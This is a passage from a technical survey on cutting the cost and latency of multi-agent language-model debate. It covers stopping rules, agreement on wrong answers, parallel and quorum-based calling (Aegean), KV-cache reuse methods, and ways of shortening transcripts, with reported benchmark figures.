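GPT-4.1 on school mathematics is the clear exception. Both figures come from the same debates, so the later rounds must have corrected more answers than they made wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the four models, scored higher at round 3 than at round 14 on all three benchmarks while using less than a quarter of the tokens. Round 3 scored higher than round 14 in eight of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the same in one and lower in three. A limit of three rounds is a good default, but developers should check it on their own model and questions.

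### Testing whether the verdicts have settled

Other rules treat stopping as a problem in statistics. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, had seven copies of a model judge other models' answers and debate their verdicts for up to ten rounds. Their test for stopping works as follows:

1. After each round, count how many of the seven judges are correct on each question.
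2. Fit a smooth curve to these counts over all the questions. The curve is a mixture of two distributions, because the judges tend to end up either nearly all right or nearly all wrong.
3. Find the largest vertical gap between the cumulative forms of this round's curve and the last round's. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
4. Stop when the gap is below 0.05 for two rounds running.

In 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the test stopped the debates after two to eight rounds, about five on average. Accuracy was at most 1.03 points lower than after ten rounds. When debaters reread the whole transcript, stopping after five rounds instead of ten cuts this reading by nearly four-fifths.

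This test can't be used to decide when to end a single debate about a new question, because it requires knowing which judges are correct and combining counts from many questions. In practice, it is a careful way to choose a fixed limit using questions with known answers.

Comparing a stopped debate only with a longer one can also hide a loss of accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench, the test stopped the debates after seven rounds at 73.7% accuracy, almost the same as the 74.0% after ten. But a single pass scored 78.7%, and a plain vote of seven scored 81.8%. The test was right that the verdicts had stabilized, but they were less accurate than before the debate.

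*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts a test by the statistician Abraham Wald, which researchers use to decide when a clinical trial has gathered enough data. In its standard form, the test keeps a running total of the evidence:

Sₜ = Σ log (probability of observation under H₁ / probability of observation under H₀)

The sequential probability ratio test accepts the hypothesis H₁ when the cumulative log-likelihood ratio Sₜ rises above log((1 − β)/α), and accepts H₀ when Sₜ falls below log(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the tolerated rate of wrongly accepting H₁, and β is the tolerated rate of wrongly accepting H₀. With both set at 5%, the bounds are about 2.9 and −2.9. Sₜ crosses a bound after a few observations when the evidence is strong, but takes longer when it is weak.

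The observations in a debate depend on one another, so the test's guaranteed error rates may not hold. A debater in round 3 has read the messages of round 2, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than a fresh opinion. The paper also assumes that a working judge of consensus already exists. The test determines only when that judge has enough material, so it can't correct the judge's errors.

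### Letting a judge end the debate

A judge can stop a debate even while the debaters still disagree. In an early method by Liang and colleagues (2023), an affirmative and a negative side argue, and a judge decides after each round whether the answer is clear. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, tested this method on seven text benchmarks with a limit of three rounds. For each of the five models they tested, its average score was between 1.7 and 12.9 points lower than that of a single pass. They blame the forced opposition, which can push a model away from correct reasoning. Their comparison doesn't show how much harm, if any, came from the judge stopping too soon.

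The judge's checks also use compute, because the judge has to read the transcript each time. In the four-round example, the judge checks after rounds 1, 2 and 3 and writes a 200-token opinion each time, which adds 3.5 single passes to a debate that never stops early. A debate that stops after round 2 needs only one extra check and still saves 7.5 single passes. If all other debates run to the limit, the rule saves compute overall when more than about a third of debates stop after round 2.

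Newer methods try to make the judge's decision more exact. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), a judge scores each debater's argument from 0 to 5 on eight criteria whenever the debaters disagree. If the same candidate scores highest in rounds 1 and 2, the debate ends with that answer. The paper takes this as a sign that the judge is stable and the reasoning correct. The repeated choice does show that the judge is stable over those two rounds, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is correct, because a judge who always prefers the more fluent debater would also choose the same one twice.

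Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SMADE-IE*, use debate to settle how to label words in a text, for example whether "Amazon" in a sentence is a company or a person. Two agents defend rival labels and attack each other's evidence. A separate scoring model measures how well the sentence supports each attack and each defence, and the program turns the scores into a probability distribution for each label's strength. The debate stops when either of two conditions holds:

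- Both distributions have barely changed since the previous round.
- The probability that the leading label is stronger than its rival exceeds a set threshold.

Both tests are useful because they detect different situations. The first ends debates in which further attacks have stopped making a difference, even if the two labels have similar scores. The second ends one-sided debates without waiting for the scores to settle. SMADE-IE used 80 to 85% fewer tokens than an earlier multi-agent method on two datasets. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to calling agents only for the labels likely to matter, so the reduction is limited evidence for the effect of the stopping tests. They also acknowledge that the scoring model's errors can affect the result.

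A developer can also train the model that ends the debate. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a moderator both to choose between continuing and stopping and to pick the final answer. An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B debaters separates the two jobs. The averages here cover five benchmarks:

| Who decides when to stop | Who picks the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at three rounds | Trained moderator | 51.9% |
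| Trained moderator | Majority vote | 52.3% |
| Trained moderator | Ordinary model judge | 54.1% |
| Trained moderator | Trained moderator | 57.3% |

Neither skill alone explains the gain. A good time to stop a debate is probably when the judge can recognise the right answer, and that time may differ between judges.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Any rule that stops a debate when the debaters agree will accept a wrong answer if they all share it. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by having Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debate 4,158 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro for four rounds.

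| Opening answers | Questions | Unanimous and wrong after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 2,195 | 117 (5.3%) |
| Different | 1,963 | 469 (23.9%) |

Nearly a quarter of the questions on which debaters initially disagreed ended with all of them agreeing on a wrong answer. The share was 34.8% in law and 12.1% in mathematics, where a debater can more easily check another's working. Debaters were much more likely to be right when they agreed before the debate than when they agreed only after it. Liu and colleagues found the same gap, with 92% accuracy when the pair's opening answers matched and 64% when they agreed only after debating.

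Some of the gap exists because disputed questions are harder. Even so, a stopping rule should treat matching opening answers as stronger evidence than agreement reached during the debate. Opening answers come from separate attempts, while a debater who agrees in round 3 may have corrected a mistake or may only have deferred to the other side.

Stopping on agreement saves a lot of computation. The debates that reached agreement took 1.4 to 1.8 rounds on average, depending on the subject, which meant four to five calls instead of the full twelve. Among those that stopped before the last round, accuracy ranged from 67.9% in law to 94.9% in mathematics.

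Li and colleagues sorted 100 failed debates by hand according to what went wrong. In 65, the debaters reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions, which Li and colleagues call "collective delusion". In another 17, the right answer appeared during the debate, but the final step failed to select it. In the rest, either a correct debater switched to the majority's wrong answer, or the debate decayed into repetition or garbled formatting. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often debates fail, but it suggests that a program that only compares answers would be unable to tell most failures from healthy agreement.

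A debate can also reach agreement before anyone has mentioned the decisive evidence. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and together these showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, and each model was tested in 400 trials.

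Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, in which people dwell on what everyone already knows and don't mention facts only they know, or don't press them once a consensus has formed.

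This problem can arise when debaters search for evidence separately or receive different parts of a long file, but not in most of the debates discussed so far, where every debater reads the same question. When debaters have different evidence, early agreement is a poor reason to stop, because it may reflect only the evidence they share. A safer rule would require each debater to list its evidence before the program compares any answers. That would add tokens to the first round, but probably fewer than another full round would. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that stronger models may have this problem less often, though even Mythos 5 groups did worse than one agent with all the facts.

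### When one side looks clearly ahead

A judge who stops a debate because one side is clearly stronger may be responding to the truth of its case or to how well it argues. A small calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose the leading side is right in 70% of debates. If the judge finds it "clearly ahead" in 60% of the debates where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong, then the stopped debates are right this often:

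0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 78%

If the judge's confidence depends only on persuasion, and is just as common when the leading side is wrong as when it is right, the figure stays at 70%. The rule then ends some debates early, but the leading side is no more likely to be right in those debates than in the rest. A developer can use questions with known answers to measure how often the judge is confident in each case. Without known answers, the developer has little evidence for judging the rule. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues study debates on subjects such as policy and city planning, and warn that consensus, majority votes and model judges' scores can all miss flattery, domination by one debater and premature agreement.

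The timing of a check can also favour one side. In the holiday example of Irving and colleagues, a judge who stopped right after Alice's objection about the passport would find Alaska clearly ahead, because Bob doesn't reply until the next turn. When debaters take turns, a fair stopping rule should allow checks only after both sides have had a chance to answer the latest objection. Even then, stopping early can leave a lie unexposed if exposing it takes several steps, which matters more when debate is used for oversight.

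### Whether more rounds would have helped

An extra round can correct an error if a debater can still add something that would change the result, such as Bob's reply or a calculation that nobody has checked. This may explain GPT-4.1's gain on school mathematics. When all the debaters share the mistake, they reread the same arguments in the next round.

Most of the evidence suggests that the second situation is more common. Li and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as they added rounds, with a slight decline on competition mathematics. On one benchmark, Hu, Tan and colleagues found that most groups of seven judges had become either all correct or all wrong within two rounds of revision. They also prove that debate improves on a majority vote under certain assumptions, including that at least one opening answer comes from a correct understanding of the question. Their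 proof gives no reason to expect more rounds to help where that condition fails. Even where it holds, their Llama result on BIG-Bench shows that debate can do worse than the vote. This is closer to the prediction of Choi and colleagues' model of belief, in which further rounds leave average accuracy unchanged.

More rounds can also lower accuracy in a debate that was working. When Liu and colleagues raised the round limit from two to six, accuracy on GPQA fell from 55.1% to 50.0%, a difference of about ten questions, while accuracy on MMLU barely changed.

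A system can pass doubtful answers to a person instead of running more rounds. In a method by Wang, Xie and colleagues, each debater gives a probability for every option, and the program averages these across debaters. It keeps each option whose average is above a cut-off, which the researchers set using questions with known answers so that the correct option is kept about 95% of the time. If only one option remains, the program gives it as the answer, and if several remain, a person chooses among them.

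After the final round, this method flagged 82% of the unanimous wrong answers (about 480 of 586) and 32% of the unanimous correct ones (about 1,095), so a person would review more than two correct answers for every error caught. In law, when the debates could stop as soon as a single option survived, the program settled only 6% of the questions by itself. The 95% guarantee doesn't cover stopping this way, because it applies to a round chosen in advance, and checking after every round gives a wrong option several chances to be the only one left.

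Sending an answer to a person whenever its average probability was below 0.95 worked almost as well. This simpler rule caught 79% of the unanimous errors and flagged 27% of the correct answers. Both methods use only the probabilities the debaters have already stated, so they add negligible computation and mainly take up the reviewer's time.

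## Running answers in parallel and reusing computation

Stopping a debate early lowers both its price and the wait for an answer. Running model calls in parallel shortens only the wait, because the debaters still read and write every token. Reusing stored results from text a model has already read mainly reduces the computation needed to process input.

### Which calls have to wait

As in the treasure chest example, the calls within a round can run together, but each round has to wait for the one before it, and the judge has to wait for the last. With n debaters and R rounds, the number of successive steps is:

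- R + 1 if the debaters speak simultaneously
- nR + 1 if they speak in turn

Three debaters over three rounds therefore take 4 steps if they speak at the same time in each round, or 10 if they take turns, including the judge's step. Replacing the judge with a vote removes one step, since counting answers takes no model call. An extra debater adds no steps when everyone speaks at once, but an extra round always adds at least one. This is another reason to prefer adding debaters to adding rounds.

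In *CortexDebate* (2025), debaters speak simultaneously because the time a turn-based debate takes grows in proportion to the number of debaters. Motger and colleagues add that speaking simultaneously reduces the influence of speaking order but can leave more conflicting or repetitive answers to reconcile at the end. Some designs alternate between simultaneous and turn-based speaking. Turn order matters more in judged debate, where one side may need to answer the other's latest point.

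Even when calls run in parallel, another round of debate can take a long time relative to the accuracy it adds. In *MADIAVE* (2025), where models infer attributes that a description leaves unstated, two rounds took 1.78 to 2.62 times as long as one and raised accuracy by 1.0 to 4.6 points. The small Phi-3.5-Vision model gained 1.3 points per second, while OpenAI's o1 gained 0.12. The paper recommends one round by default.

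### Waiting for the slowest debater

Counting steps gives the right wait only if all calls take equally long. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, timed GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 as they debated school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and competition mathematics (AIME). These are the times per round:

| Questions | Fastest model | Middle model | Slowest model |
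|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.3 s | 4.4 s | 15.2 s |
| MMLU | 2.5 s | 5.8 s | 45.0 s |
| AIME | 5.8 s | 29.4 s | 370.6 s |

Suppose three debaters speak for three rounds at the GSM8K speeds of 1.3, 4.4 and 15.2 seconds per call, and a judge then takes 3 seconds. If they speak in turn, the user waits 3 × (1.3 + 4.4 + 15.2) + 3 = 65.7 seconds. If they speak simultaneously, each round lasts as long as its slowest call, and the user waits 3 × 15.2 + 3 = 48.6 seconds. Running the debaters in parallel reduces the number of sequential steps from ten to four but shortens the wait by only about a quarter. If every debater took 4.4 seconds per call, it would shorten the wait from 42.6 seconds to 16.2.

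Leaving out the slowest model wouldn't solve this, because the slowest model changes from round to round. On GSM8K it was DeepSeek-R1 in 50% of rounds, GPT-5 mini in 42% and Gemini in 8%.

Larger groups also wait longer, even though the number of steps stays the same, because they are more likely to include a slow call. If a call takes 5 seconds nine times out of ten and 30 seconds otherwise, the average wait per round is 7.5 seconds with one debater, 11.8 with three and 19.2 with eight.

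A program can avoid some of the wait for slow calls by launching more calls than it needs. The method in *Thinking Short and Right Over Thinking Long* (2025) starts N answers when it needs only M and cancels the rest once M have finished, so it doesn't have to wait for the slowest ones. The cancelled calls still use tokens, and the method favours short answers, which could be a problem on questions that need long working.

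### Votes in small batches

A program that requests seven answers at once uses compute for all seven, even if the first four to arrive agree and so decide the vote. Requesting them one at a time avoids this waste, but the user has to wait for each answer in turn.

*EMS* (2026) describes a compromise in which the program first calls, in parallel, the smallest number of voters that could settle the vote. For N possible voters, this is (N + 1)/2 rounded up. If they all agree, the program stops. Otherwise it adds voters until the remaining ones can't change the winner.

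For example, suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. For a vote of seven, the averages are:

| How the program asks | Calls | Successive steps |
|---|---|---|
| All seven at once | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Four at once, then the other three if needed | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| One at a time until one answer has four votes | 4.4 | 4.4 |

All three methods choose the same answer. The two-batch version saves most of the calls that can be saved and adds only a third of a step to the average wait. On harder questions, the first four answers would agree less often, so the program would save fewer calls.

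Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, tested the exact version of this rule, which stops once the remaining answers can't change the winner. With a budget of 16 calls, it saved 28 to 30% of them and never changed the result. The rule is guaranteed to choose the same answer as the full vote, even when that answer is wrong.

Batches still lengthen the wait. With 16 calls in batches of four, even unanimous answers take two or three batches to settle the vote, depending on how the program breaks ties. If every batch takes the same time, the user waits at least two or three times as long as with all 16 calls at once.

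Looser rules can stop sooner. *BARS* (2026) describes one that stops when the last few answers (three, for example) match. This can end on an answer that the full vote would have rejected. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, its first three answers are all wrong 6.4% of the time.

Another compromise, when the reasoning is long, is to stop calls that are already running. The method in *MARS* (2026) starts all the answers in parallel and pauses at set points to ask each model for its current answer. If the result of the vote looks unlikely to change, it stops the calls. Otherwise, it discards those replies and lets the reasoning continue. This keeps the short wait of parallel running and avoids generating the rest of the reasoning once the calls stop, though each check uses some extra tokens.

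### Aegean and agreement by a quorum

These methods are designed for independent answers. In a debate, the next round needs the messages of the current one, so a program that moves on early has to leave some messages out. Ruan and colleagues built a system called Aegean that does this, using ideas from the protocols that keep copies of a database consistent when some servers fail. A debate in Aegean runs as follows:

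1. A coordinator sends the question to all the debaters.
2. Once a majority (the quorum) have replied, it sends their answers and reasoning to everyone for the next round, without waiting for the others.
3. An answer becomes the candidate when at least α debaters give it.
4. If it keeps that support for β rounds in a row, the coordinator returns it and cancels any calls still running.

The default is three debaters, α = 2, β = 2 and at most five rounds. In one of the paper's examples, the debaters open with 17, 17 and 13, and the correct answer is 13. One of the two that answered 17 switches to 13 after reading the others' reasoning. The new majority has lasted only one round, so the debate continues until 13 keeps its majority in round 3. Stopping at the first majority would have returned 17. On GSM8K, accuracy was 85% with β = 1 and about 98% with β = 2. Setting β = 4 took twice as long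 as β = 1 and was no more accurate than β = 2.

Ruan and colleagues compared Aegean with a debate in which each round ends only when every agent has answered. The waiting times below are for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used through a public service. IMO refers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Questions | Wait, ordinary debate | Wait, Aegean | Output tokens, ordinary debate | Output tokens, Aegean | Token reduction |
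|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.2 s | 8.0 s | 5,700 | 1,300 | 4.4 times |
| MMLU | 57.2 s | 13.8 s | 10,700 | 3,300 | 3.3 times |
| AIME | 72.5 s | 26.4 s | 59,900 | 46,000 | 1.3 times |
| IMO | 543.6 s | 198.8 s | 73,800 | 64,800 | 1.1 times |

Aegean's accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of ordinary debate's. Aegean scored 97% on GSM8K and 47% on the olympiad problems, compared with 98% and 49.5% for ordinary debate. Both scored 60% on AIME.

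The large token reductions on easy questions probably come mostly from stopping after fewer rounds. Debates on GSM8K and MMLU settled in 2.0 to 2.3 rounds on average, while the ordinary debate ran to a fixed round limit. AIME debates needed 4.1 rounds, which left little to gain from stopping early, but waiting time still fell by a factor of 2.7. Much of that reduction must come from not waiting for the slowest model. Cancelling a call late saves few tokens because the model has already processed its input and generated much of its answer.

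Another test, using five open models on the olympiad problems, comes closer to isolating the quorum's effect. Requiring all five to agree instead of three raised the time from 1,346 to 1,695 seconds and the tokens from 127,000 to 143,000, while accuracy stayed at about 43%.

Ruan and colleagues also ran open models on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and report waits up to 20 times shorter. That figure comes from a test in which AIME problems arrived at one per second. Aegean took about 325 seconds, while an ordinary six-round debate took 6,571. Most of the 6,571 seconds was probably spent waiting for earlier debates to finish. Aegean was 2.9 times faster than a four-round debate at the same arrival rate.

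The paper proves that Aegean's answers never get worse from round to round, but the proof assumes that a debater who reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. The paper's own test doesn't fully support that assumption. When a small Llama model read DeepSeek-R1's solutions to AIME problems, its accuracy rose from 3% to 54%, still well below the 70% that DeepSeek-R1 had scored before the exchange. In other studies, debaters often gave up correct answers, so the measured accuracy is better evidence for Aegean than the proof.

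A rule that adapts the number of rounds can shorten or lengthen the wait for an answer. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports a median of 12.1 seconds on GSM8K with its stopping rule, compared with 42.2 seconds for a debate of fixed length. On MMLU, debates with the stopping rule took 116.1 seconds and fixed-length debates took 52.5, because 99.5% of the adaptive debates ran to their limit of eight rounds. A user with a deadline needs a low limit on rounds as well as a stopping rule.

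### Sharing a transcript exactly

If the debaters are copies of one model, prefix caching could let them reuse the same computation for the transcript. Many programs prevent this by putting each debater's role, such as "You are a sceptic", at the start of its input, so no two inputs begin the same way.

The simplest remedy is to put the question and transcript first and the role last. In the running example, a three-round debate could then read 5,500 of its 11,100 input tokens from the cache. If cached input costs a twentieth as much as fresh input, the price of the debate falls from 9.7 to 7.8 times that of a single pass. With six rounds, the price falls from 25 to 16 times that of a single pass. These figures exclude any charge for storing the cache.

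Running calls in parallel reduces this saving a little, because when both debaters start a round together, neither can reuse the other's processing of the new messages. If the second call started just after the model had finished processing the input for the first, the computation for a three-round debate could fall to that of 7.0 single passes.

Putting the shared text first and each debater's role at the end works through an ordinary paid service with prefix caching, and needs no control over the hardware. It doesn't help if each debater has a long private history before the shared text, or if the program rewrites the transcript between rounds, for example to summarise it. Moving the role may also affect how well a model follows it, so a developer should compare answers from before and after the change.

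### Why a copied cache can mislead

When the shared text can't come first, a program could copy each message's cache from one debater's input to another's. But the stored results for a token depend on its position and on all the text before it, so the same message has a different cache under a different role.

*LatentRemedy* (2026) gives an example from a task about capital punishment. A model has to pick from a list the argument that matches the abolition side's point that the death penalty is irreversible. It chooses correctly with a fresh cache, but picks the wrong argument from the same list when it reuses the cache from the opposing side's task, which was about saving the state money.

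Reusing another agent's cache can greatly reduce accuracy. *RebaseKV* (Qin, M S and colleagues, 2026) tested five copies of a Qwen model with different roles on GSM8K. When each agent used the previous agent's cache for its whole answer, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 75.4%. The programming expert agent wrote code in only 3% of cases, versus 100% when it read its own instructions normally.

### KVCOMM, TokenDance and RebaseKV

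Three recent systems are designed to reuse the cache without this damage. All three change the software that runs the model, so a developer needs open-weight models on GPUs they control. Customers of a commercial service would have to rely on the provider to install these systems.

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *KVCOMM*, estimate how a new role would change the cache, using earlier messages as examples:

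1. The model processes a message without any role in front of it, which gives a base cache.
2. For a set of example messages, called anchors, the program also stores the difference between the base cache and the cache under each role.
3. For a new message, it finds anchors with similar wording and enough length, and gives closer anchors more weight.
4. It adjusts the base cache to the message's new position and adds the weighted average of the anchors' differences.
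5. If no anchor is close enough, the model reads the input normally and the message becomes a new anchor.

As a formula, with wₐ for the weight of anchor a:

estimated cache = base cache + Σ wₐ × (difference stored for anchor a)

In a timing test with five agents, KVCOMM cut the fifth agent's wait for its first token from about 430 to 55 milliseconds, a 7.8-fold speedup. The first agent gained almost nothing because it had no earlier messages to reuse. The speedup was smaller with shorter texts, averaging 2.2-fold for three agents in the shortest setting.

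*TokenDance* (Bian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that all the agents in a round receive the same new messages. Earlier methods correct the cached messages separately for each agent. TokenDance does the shared part of the correction once for the whole group, which made prefill up to 1.9 times as fast. It stores one agent's cache in full and only the differences for the others. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ten agents need the memory of about 1.8 full caches instead of ten. One GPU could serve up to 2.7 times as many agents within a limit of 1.5 seconds per round.

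Bian and colleagues tested TokenDance on simulated societies, not on debates with known answers, so they don't report its effect on accuracy. The TokenDance prototype gives the same output as CacheBlend, an older method that recomputes only the tokens whose stored results differ most. In tests by Ye and colleagues, CacheBlend scored 57.1% on GSM8K with five agents, compared with 81.7% for full computation. Ye and colleagues used their own version of CacheBlend, and TokenDance can work with other correction methods, but a developer should check the prototype's accuracy before using it for debate.

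RebaseKV uses the copied cache only for the first few tokens. While the model writes them, the GPU builds the correct cache. The model then reprocesses those tokens with the correct cache and continues its answer. In a test on one GPU, the first token arrived after 46 milliseconds instead of 135.

Even a few tokens can change an answer. The last agent in the GSM8K test was supposed to state the answer immediately, but the copied cache made it start a step-by-step explanation. The median length of its answers grew from 7 tokens to 240, and some were cut off at the length limit. When Qin and colleagues gave this agent a correct cache from the start, the loss of accuracy disappeared.

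The table compares results on GSM8K with five agents:

| Method | Tested by | Accuracy, full computation | Accuracy, with reuse | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KVCOMM | Ye and colleagues | 81.7% | 79.6% | up to 7.8 times shorter |
| KVCOMM | Qin and colleagues | 90.6% | 83.1% | 1.3 times longer |
| RebaseKV, four agents reuse | Qin and colleagues | 90.6% | 88.0% | 3.0 times shorter |
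| RebaseKV, last agent exact | Qin and colleagues | 91.8% | 91.8% | 2.9 times shorter |

The speed in the first row comes from the separate timing test. The two results for KVCOMM disagree on both speed and accuracy. Qin and colleagues' result suggests that KVCOMM's gains depend heavily on the set-up, though they were testing a rival to their own method and their 83.1% has a large margin of error of 4.8 points. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SparseX* that KVCOMM restricts the length and meaning of the text between reused messages. Their system allows any mixture of new and reused text, and recomputes the tokens that the new text makes most important.

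Approximate cache reuse can make a judge less reliable. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Llama model as a judge choosing among four answers that other copies had written independently. When the judge reused caches through KVCOMM, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.3% to 39.6%, and it picked the same candidate as a judge with a fresh cache only 59% of the time. This is probably because each candidate's cache was computed without the other candidates, while a judge has to compare them. On programming problems, accuracy rose slightly with reuse, but the judge still often chose a different candidate. A debate usually has only one judge call, so avoiding this risk by computing the judge's cache in full adds little computation.

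### How much faster the debate becomes

Most of these results measure the time to the first token, which matters to a person watching a reply appear. In a debate, though, the next debater can't start until the whole message is ready. In KVCOMM's timing test, the fifth agent saved about 0.37 seconds. At the speed of that test, a full 512-token message takes about 11 seconds to write, so the wait for the message falls by only about 3%. Qin and colleagues measured the total time for a five-agent run and found that RebaseKV changed it by 1% or less.

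Reuse may matter more to whoever runs the GPUs. In the earlier estimate of processor time, reading accounted for 22% of a three-round debate and 34% of a six-round one. KVCOMM and TokenDance skip part of this reading, which frees the GPU for other questions, but RebaseKV skips none of it because the GPU still builds every correct cache.

None of the three can share a cache between different models, because stored results depend on a model's parameters. *PrefillShare* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes sharing possible between specialised versions of one model by using the original model to process all the input and retraining only the versions that write the output. Accuracy stayed within about one point of ordinary specialised models, and under heavy load the system cut the wait for the slowest 5% of requests by a factor of up to 4.5. A team of Claude, GPT and Gemini models can't use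 this method, so each model has to process the transcript itself.

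## Shortening and summarising the transcript

Caching reduces the computation needed to reread the transcript but doesn't shorten it. A developer can instead give the models less to read by leaving out old rounds, passing messages to fewer debaters, or replacing the transcript with something shorter. Each method leaves out text that a debater or judge might have needed. The savings are smaller when models reason privately at length, because rereading is then a small part of the total computation.

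### Leaving out old rounds

Last-round visibility, where debaters read only the previous round's messages, probably discards the least information, because debaters tend to restate their answer and working each round. But if B ignores A's objection in round 2, the debaters won't see that objection again unless A repeats it.

When *GroupDebate* tested this rule on its own, token use fell and accuracy stayed almost the same. The paper shows the result only in a chart, and the debate used for comparison already passed summaries between rounds.

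Prefix caching removes most of the saving from last-round visibility. With cached input at a twentieth of the normal price, six rounds of the running example cost 15.7 single passes with the full transcript and 16.7 with last-round visibility. The rule costs more because the judge's input matches earlier inputs only as far as round 1, and everything after that is charged at full price. If a vote replaces the judge, the rule saves money, but only about 0.4 single passes.

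### Sending messages to fewer debaters

*GroupDebate* splits the debaters into small groups. The debaters in each group read one another's messages for two rounds. A model then summarises each group's discussion, every debater reads all the summaries, and the groups resume.

Suppose six debaters speak for four rounds with last-round visibility. In an ordinary debate, each debater reads six messages in each of the last three rounds, which makes 108 message readings in total. If the debaters are split into two groups of three, each reads only three messages or summaries per round, which makes 54 readings. Writing the two summaries takes six more, so the total is 60, or 44% fewer. In a test of this arrangement with GPT-3.5 on MMLU, total tokens also fell by 44%, from 36,000 to 20,300, and accuracy rose from 68.8% to 76.1%.

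These are the results for five DeepSeek-V3 debaters over three rounds, with a vote of 40 independent answers for comparison:

| Questions | Ordinary debate | Tokens | Grouped debate | Tokens | Vote of 40 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 54.0% | 74,800 | 54.0% | 45,600 | 50.0% | 87,100 |
| MMLU | 86.7% | 42,000 | 87.3% | 17,300 | 88.4% | 16,400 |
| MATH | 85.2% | 33,000 | 86.0% | 24,400 | 84.4% | 33,200 |

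Grouping used 26 to 59% fewer tokens here without lowering accuracy. On GSM8K it used 58% fewer, but accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The vote did about as well overall, but it would cost more than its token counts suggest because most of them are output tokens.

*S²-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the groups and also filters the messages. It illustrates the problem with a question that asks debaters to count the pieces of laundry in 80 hotel rooms. Each room has two sheets, one comforter, twice as many pillowcases as sheets and twice as many towels as pillowcases. Two debaters answer 1,200, but the third counts two pillowcases per room instead of four and answers 720. In an ordinary debate, the third debater reads two nearly identical solutions.

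Under S²-MAD, a program compares the debaters' final answers and drops any message whose answer matches the recipient's own or one the recipient has already received. If two of three debaters agree, the third reads one solution instead of two, and the other two read only the third's. A debater that receives no conflicting answer skips its turn, which saves a call. The filter also hides how many debaters hold each view. This might protect a correct minority from pressure to conform, but it removes useful evidence when the majority is right.

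With five GPT-4 debaters over four rounds on GSM8K, S²-MAD used 2,780 tokens instead of 50,400 (94.5% fewer), and accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.2%. The largest drop in accuracy in the main results was on MMLU with GPT-4, from 90.8% to 88.1%.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on GSM8K with GPT-3.5:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 85.4% | 18,000 |
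| S²-MAD | 85.6% | 4,730 |
| Without early stopping | 84.4% | 4,990 |
| Without skipped turns | 80.8% | 9,450 |
| Without the message filter | 87.6% | 13,400 |

The filter accounts for the largest saving, but accuracy was two points higher without it. Much of the saving on easy questions probably comes from debates in which the debaters agree from the start, which a gate would have skipped.

The method saves far less when debaters disagree. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* reran it with three different models on hard questions. Compared with a full debate, cost fell by only 3 to 8%, and accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. Different models give more varied answers, so there is less for the filter to remove. The rerun's cost measure also weighted output more heavily than input, while a filter mainly reduces input. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the saving depends on how consistent the answers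 are.

Jiang and colleagues send even fewer messages. Their method, SVR-MAD, tests one debater at a time:

1. Rank the debaters by a confidence signal from their opening answers, and pick the highest.
2. Show this debater the messages of its strongest opponents, each in a separate exchange.
3. Score the debater by how often it keeps its answer.
4. Return its answer if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise, test the debater who now ranks highest, and take a vote if the budget runs out.

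The score is a "survival rate":

SVR = (r − c) / D

D is the number of challenges, r is the number after which the debater kept its answer, and c is the number after which it changed its answer. A debater that keeps its answer twice and changes it once scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

They compared the three methods on questions where six opening answers differed:

| Model and questions | GroupDebate | Tokens | S²-MAD | Tokens | SVR-MAD | Tokens |
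|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, olympiad mathematics | 41.8% | 164,100 | 42.1% | 131,400 | 42.8% | 82,100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, expert questions | 20.2% | 111,000 | 21.0% | 67,700 | 21.4% | 39,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, olympiad mathematics | 40.1% | 234,600 | 36.8% | 154,700 | 41.5% | 91,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, expert questions | 14.9% | 108,700 | 16.7% | 71,700 | 16.7% | 30,300 |

SVR-MAD used 38 to 61% fewer tokens than the more accurate of the other two. These token savings are large and consistent. Each row covers fewer than 300 questions, though, so most of the accuracy differences are only a few answers.

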